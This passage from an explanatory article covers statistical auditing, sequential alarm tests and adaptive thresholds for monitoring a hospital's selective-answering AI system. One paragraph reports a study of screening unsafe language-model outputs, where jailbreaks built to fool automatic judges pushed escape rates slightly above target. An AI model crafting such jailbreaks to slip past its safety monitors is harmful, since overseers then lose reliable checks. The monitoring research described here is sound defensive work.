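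Suppose the audit covers 100 questions of every kind, and the system answers 42 of them. If 25 of the 100 are bad and the system answers one of those, the upper limits at 95% confidence are 17.6% for the type I error, 10.8% for the selective error and 4.7% for the joint error. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. As with calibration, the hospital must name the rates before it looks at the labels. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) adds that the auditor may decide when to stop during the audit, but only under a stopping rule written down beforehand and known to be valid.

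For operators who can't collect a second sample, Zwart suggests a leave-one-out estimate. The hospital removes each case in turn, resets the threshold from the rest, and notes whether the system would have answered the removed case. The system would have answered only the highest-scoring of the 15 bad cases, which gives an estimated type I error of 6.7%, close to the 6.3% average from the ranking argument. In one of Zwart's tests, on molecular toxicity, the leave-one-out estimate of one error rate was 7.3%, and a separate audit gave 7.0%. Zwart recommends the method only for planning because it carries no guarantee.

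### Checking every week

A single audit covers only one period, so suppose the hospital audits 100 answers every week to check whether the selective error has risen above 5%. Each audit takes a pharmacist 25 hours. The hospital raises an alarm if it finds ten or more errors in a week's audit.

| True selective error | Chance of an alarm in one week, at 10 errors | Chance of an alarm in one week, at 13 errors |
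|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 15% | 94% | 75% |

If 2.8% of weeks produce a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 26 weeks is $1-0.972^{26}$, or 52%. Raising the alarm level to 13 errors reduces that chance to 3.7%, but then, if the true error rate is 15%, the hospital gets no alarm in a quarter of weeks.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows the same problem in a simulation that recomputed an ordinary confidence limit each time new data arrived. The chance of at least one false alarm soon exceeded the intended 10%. An operator with no end date can divide δ over an endless series of checks, for example by giving the $i$-th check $6\delta/(\pi^2i^2)$, so that the shares add up to δ. But this counts the risk of each check separately even when the checks share most of their data,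 which makes the confidence limits much looser than necessary.

### Betting against the threshold

A sequential test lets the hospital check the results after every audited answer without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. It uses the same kind of bet as the two-threshold method from Rava and Gang, except that the gambler now bets the error rate is *above* the limit.

The gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and guesses that the error rate is 10% instead of 5%. After each audited answer, the fortune is multiplied by $0.10/0.05=2$ if the answer was wrong and by $0.90/0.95\approx0.947$ if it was right. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

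$$0.05\times2+0.95\times\frac{0.90}{0.95}=1,$$

so the game is fair. If the true rate is lower, the gambler loses on average.

The hospital raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, no matter how many answers the hospital audits or how often it checks the fortune. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the fortune reaches 20. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average final fortune is at most 1. If the fortune reached 20 in more than one history out of 20, those histories alone would bring the average above 1.

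The guess affects only how fast the test works. This table gives ranges for the average number of audited answers before an alarm, because the fortune usually overshoots 20 a little.

| True selective error | Guess of 10% | Guess of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145–179 | 307–420 |
| 15% | 52–64 | 43–58 |

The modest guess is better here because it takes slightly longer to detect an error rate of 15% but about half as long to detect a rate of 10%. With a guess of 15%, the fortune tends to shrink unless the true error rate is above 9.2%, so the test would probably miss a rise to 8%. The hospital could also divide its stake among several guesses, because a mixture of fair games is also fair.

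This test is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good period. If the error rate is 2% for ten weeks, the fortune shrinks to almost nothing. If the rate then jumps to 15%, the gambler needs about 730 audited answers to win back the losses and reach 20, instead of about 60. One remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, starts a new bet of 1 at every audited answer and raises an alarm when the combined fortunes reach a level $c$. Recent bets dominate the sum, so old losses no longer matter. The guarantee is weaker, since a false alarm will come eventually. The average wait for one is at least $c$ audited answers, so at 100 audits a week, a level of 5,200 gives an average wait of at least a year.

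### How quickly the tests detect a change

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the error rate in deployment with the rate before launch. They calculate an upper limit on the old rate from a labelled sample, and a lower limit on the new rate that is valid at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. It allows labels to arrive late or in batches, and it ignores harmless changes. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Of these distortions, only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10% tolerance, although it looks like the mildest one to a person.

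Conformal test martingales instead bet on conformal $p$-values. Each new labelled case gets one, which is its rank among earlier cases expressed as a fraction. If nothing has changed, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy can be expected to profit. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with Podkopaev and Ramdas's after changing the relationship between inputs and correct labels in three data sets. The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm. The chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 1% in the first two columns of results, and the average wait for a false alarm was at least 20,000 cases in the last two.

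| Data | Martingale | Tracking the error rate | Martingale, with restarts | Tracking, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingales were three to five times as fast without restarts, but restarting them removed most of that advantage. They also react to any change in the scores, harmful or not. In another experiment, a change in the population made the predictions more reliable, and the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted version that Prinster and colleagues propose avoided this by reweighting the old cases to match the new mix, and it raises an alarm when reweighting is no longer enough. A second martingale that uses only the inputs helps to find the cause. If both raise an alarm, the mix of questions has probably changed too much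 to correct. If only the main one does, the right answers to the same questions have probably changed.

These delays are measured in labelled cases. For the hospital, labelling even 116 cases would take 29 hours of a pharmacist's time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human labels needed with prediction-powered inference, which corrects a model's labels using a few human ones. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the model's labels are. Methods that use no human labels have to assume something about the accuracy of the model's probabilities, which is hard to check after a shift. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reduces labelling by collecting labels unevenly. It reserves some for periodic checks, collects a short burst after surprising results,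 and tests any change to the system before keeping it.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Instead of waiting for an alarm, the operator can move the threshold a little after every case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target in the conformal rule with a working level $\alpha_t$ and update it by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

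where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. To limit the type I error, the hospital would apply this to bad cases only. With a 20% target and a step of 0.005, the level falls by 0.4 percentage points when a bad case gets through and rises by 0.1 points when the system refuses one. The two balance when one bad case in five gets through.

The long-run promise follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ bad cases,

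$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

The level can't fall below $-\gamma$, because as soon as it is negative the system refuses everything, makes no errors, and the level rises again. Rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t\le\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This guarantee needs no assumption about the data, so it holds even if attackers choose the questions. But it is weak until many bad cases have accumulated. With a starting value of 20%, the extra term is 41 percentage points after 100 bad cases and 4.1 points after 1,000. A larger step shrinks the term faster but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

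The promise also doesn't limit the error rate in any particular week. A system that refused every bad case for four weeks and answered every one in the fifth would meet a 20% target if each week brought the same number of bad cases. Good weeks make the next bad one worse, since 100 refusals in a row raise the working level from 20% to 30%. With only 15 calibration cases, the threshold also moves in coarse steps. It starts at the third-highest bad score and moves up to the second-highest only after four errors in a row.

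Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target. It kept coverage over two-year windows close to the target, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed badly. Unlike the hospital, they always learned the true outcome the next day.

Missing labels make the update unsafe. If only refused cases get labels, the hospital never records an error. Each refused bad case raises the level by 0.1 points and nothing lowers it, so the system answers more and more bad cases.

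### Updating with partial feedback

Random audits correct the update if each result is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being observed. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) does this by dividing the step by that chance. If the hospital audits a tenth of its answers, an error found in an audit lowers the level by 4 points instead of 0.4. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) proves a long-run limit for a related method. The limit loosens as audits become rarer, and it holds on average over the random choice of what to audit.

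Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, designed a method for exactly the hospital's situation. A person reviews every case below the threshold and a random share $q$ of those above it. With a 20% target and $q$ at 10%, the method lowers the threshold by $0.2\eta$ for each bad case found below it and raises it by $7\eta$ for each one found in a spot check, where $\eta$ is the step size. The expected number of bad cases that escape review, divided by the expected number of bad cases $n$, then differs from the target by at most

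$$\frac{1/\eta+1/q}{n}.$$

With $\eta$ at 0.01, the limit is 11 percentage points after 1,000 bad cases. Raising $\eta$ to 0.05 cuts it to 3 points, but a single spot check could then raise the threshold by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating once per batch is more practical for a pharmacy, but it multiplies the $1/q$ term by the largest batch size. With batches of 100 and $\eta$ at 0.01, the limit is ten times as large.

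The guarantee assumes that the reviewer corrects an error before anyone acts on it. If the hospital audits answers after nurses have read them, the share of bad cases that reach a nurse is about 22% rather than 20%.

Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on screening unsafe responses from language models, with GPT-5.4 as the automatic judge and human labels as the ground truth. On a benchmark of 7,040 responses, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review was close to the target. On another of 1,361 responses, which included jailbreaks built to fool automatic judges, the share slightly exceeded the target for two of the three methods.

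*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, in which the system gets a label only when it declines to predict. The system therefore declines at random on a small share of cases to collect labels. On 8,584 prompts sorted by safety risk, it used labels for about 5% and did nearly as well as adaptive conformal inference with every label. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result. With 32 candidate thresholds and 8,584 prompts, it allows coverage to fall 23 percentage points below the chosen level. Narrowing that gap to 5 points would take about 840,000 prompts.

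Users' ratings are another source of labels. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) limits the long-run selective error using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer given. Each rating also applies to every lower threshold, since those thresholds would have let the same answer through. After $T$ questions, the excess over the target error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. But the ratings have to be correct, and a nurse who can't tell that a dose is wrong will give it a thumbs-up.

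All of these methods need hundreds or thousands of cases before their guarantees are informative. With a few dozen labels a month, the hospital is probably better off with a fixed threshold, a sequential test and an occasional recalibration.

### Which cases to use when recalibrating

The simplest source of new calibration cases is a random share of all questions, chosen before the system scores them. The pharmacist labels these whether or not the system answers, so they represent all incoming questions. The hospital can also use the labels it already has from refused cases, but it must sample them at the same rate as it audits answers. If it audits a tenth of the answers, it should keep a random tenth of the refused cases.

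Whether the hospital can keep old cases depends on what has changed. If the audits show no problem and neither the system nor the wards have changed, it can add new cases to the original sixty. This is a judgement, because a test can miss a change. If the mix of questions has shifted in a known way, reweighting may keep some old cases usable. If the model has changed, the hospital can reuse the old questions, but the pharmacist has to judge the new replies, because the old labels describe replies that the new model may not give. Cases that came from complaints still don't belong in the calibration set.

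Each recalibration also risks drawing an unlucky sample. If the hospital recalibrates monthly on fresh cases with δ at 5%, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 thresholds misses its target can reach $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. To be 95% confident in all 12, the hospital has to divide the 5% among them, which requires more bad cases for each recalibration.

| Recalibration plan | Failure allowance for this threshold | Bad cases needed, 20% target |
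|---|---|---|
| Once | 5% | 14 |
| Any of 4 | 1.25% | 20 |
| Any of 12 | 0.42% | 25 |
| First of an open-ended series | 3.0% | 16 |
| Fourth of an open-ended series | 0.19% | 29 |
| Twelfth of an open-ended series | 0.02% | 38 |

The last three rows use the $1/i^2$ division from the weekly checks, which suits a hospital that recalibrates only after an alarm and can't know how many alarms there will be. The allowance for each recalibration depends only on how many came before it, so the hospital may recalibrate whenever it likes, provided it uses fresh cases and keeps the resulting threshold. If the hospital discards a threshold because the system refuses too often, drawing another sample counts as another recalibration.
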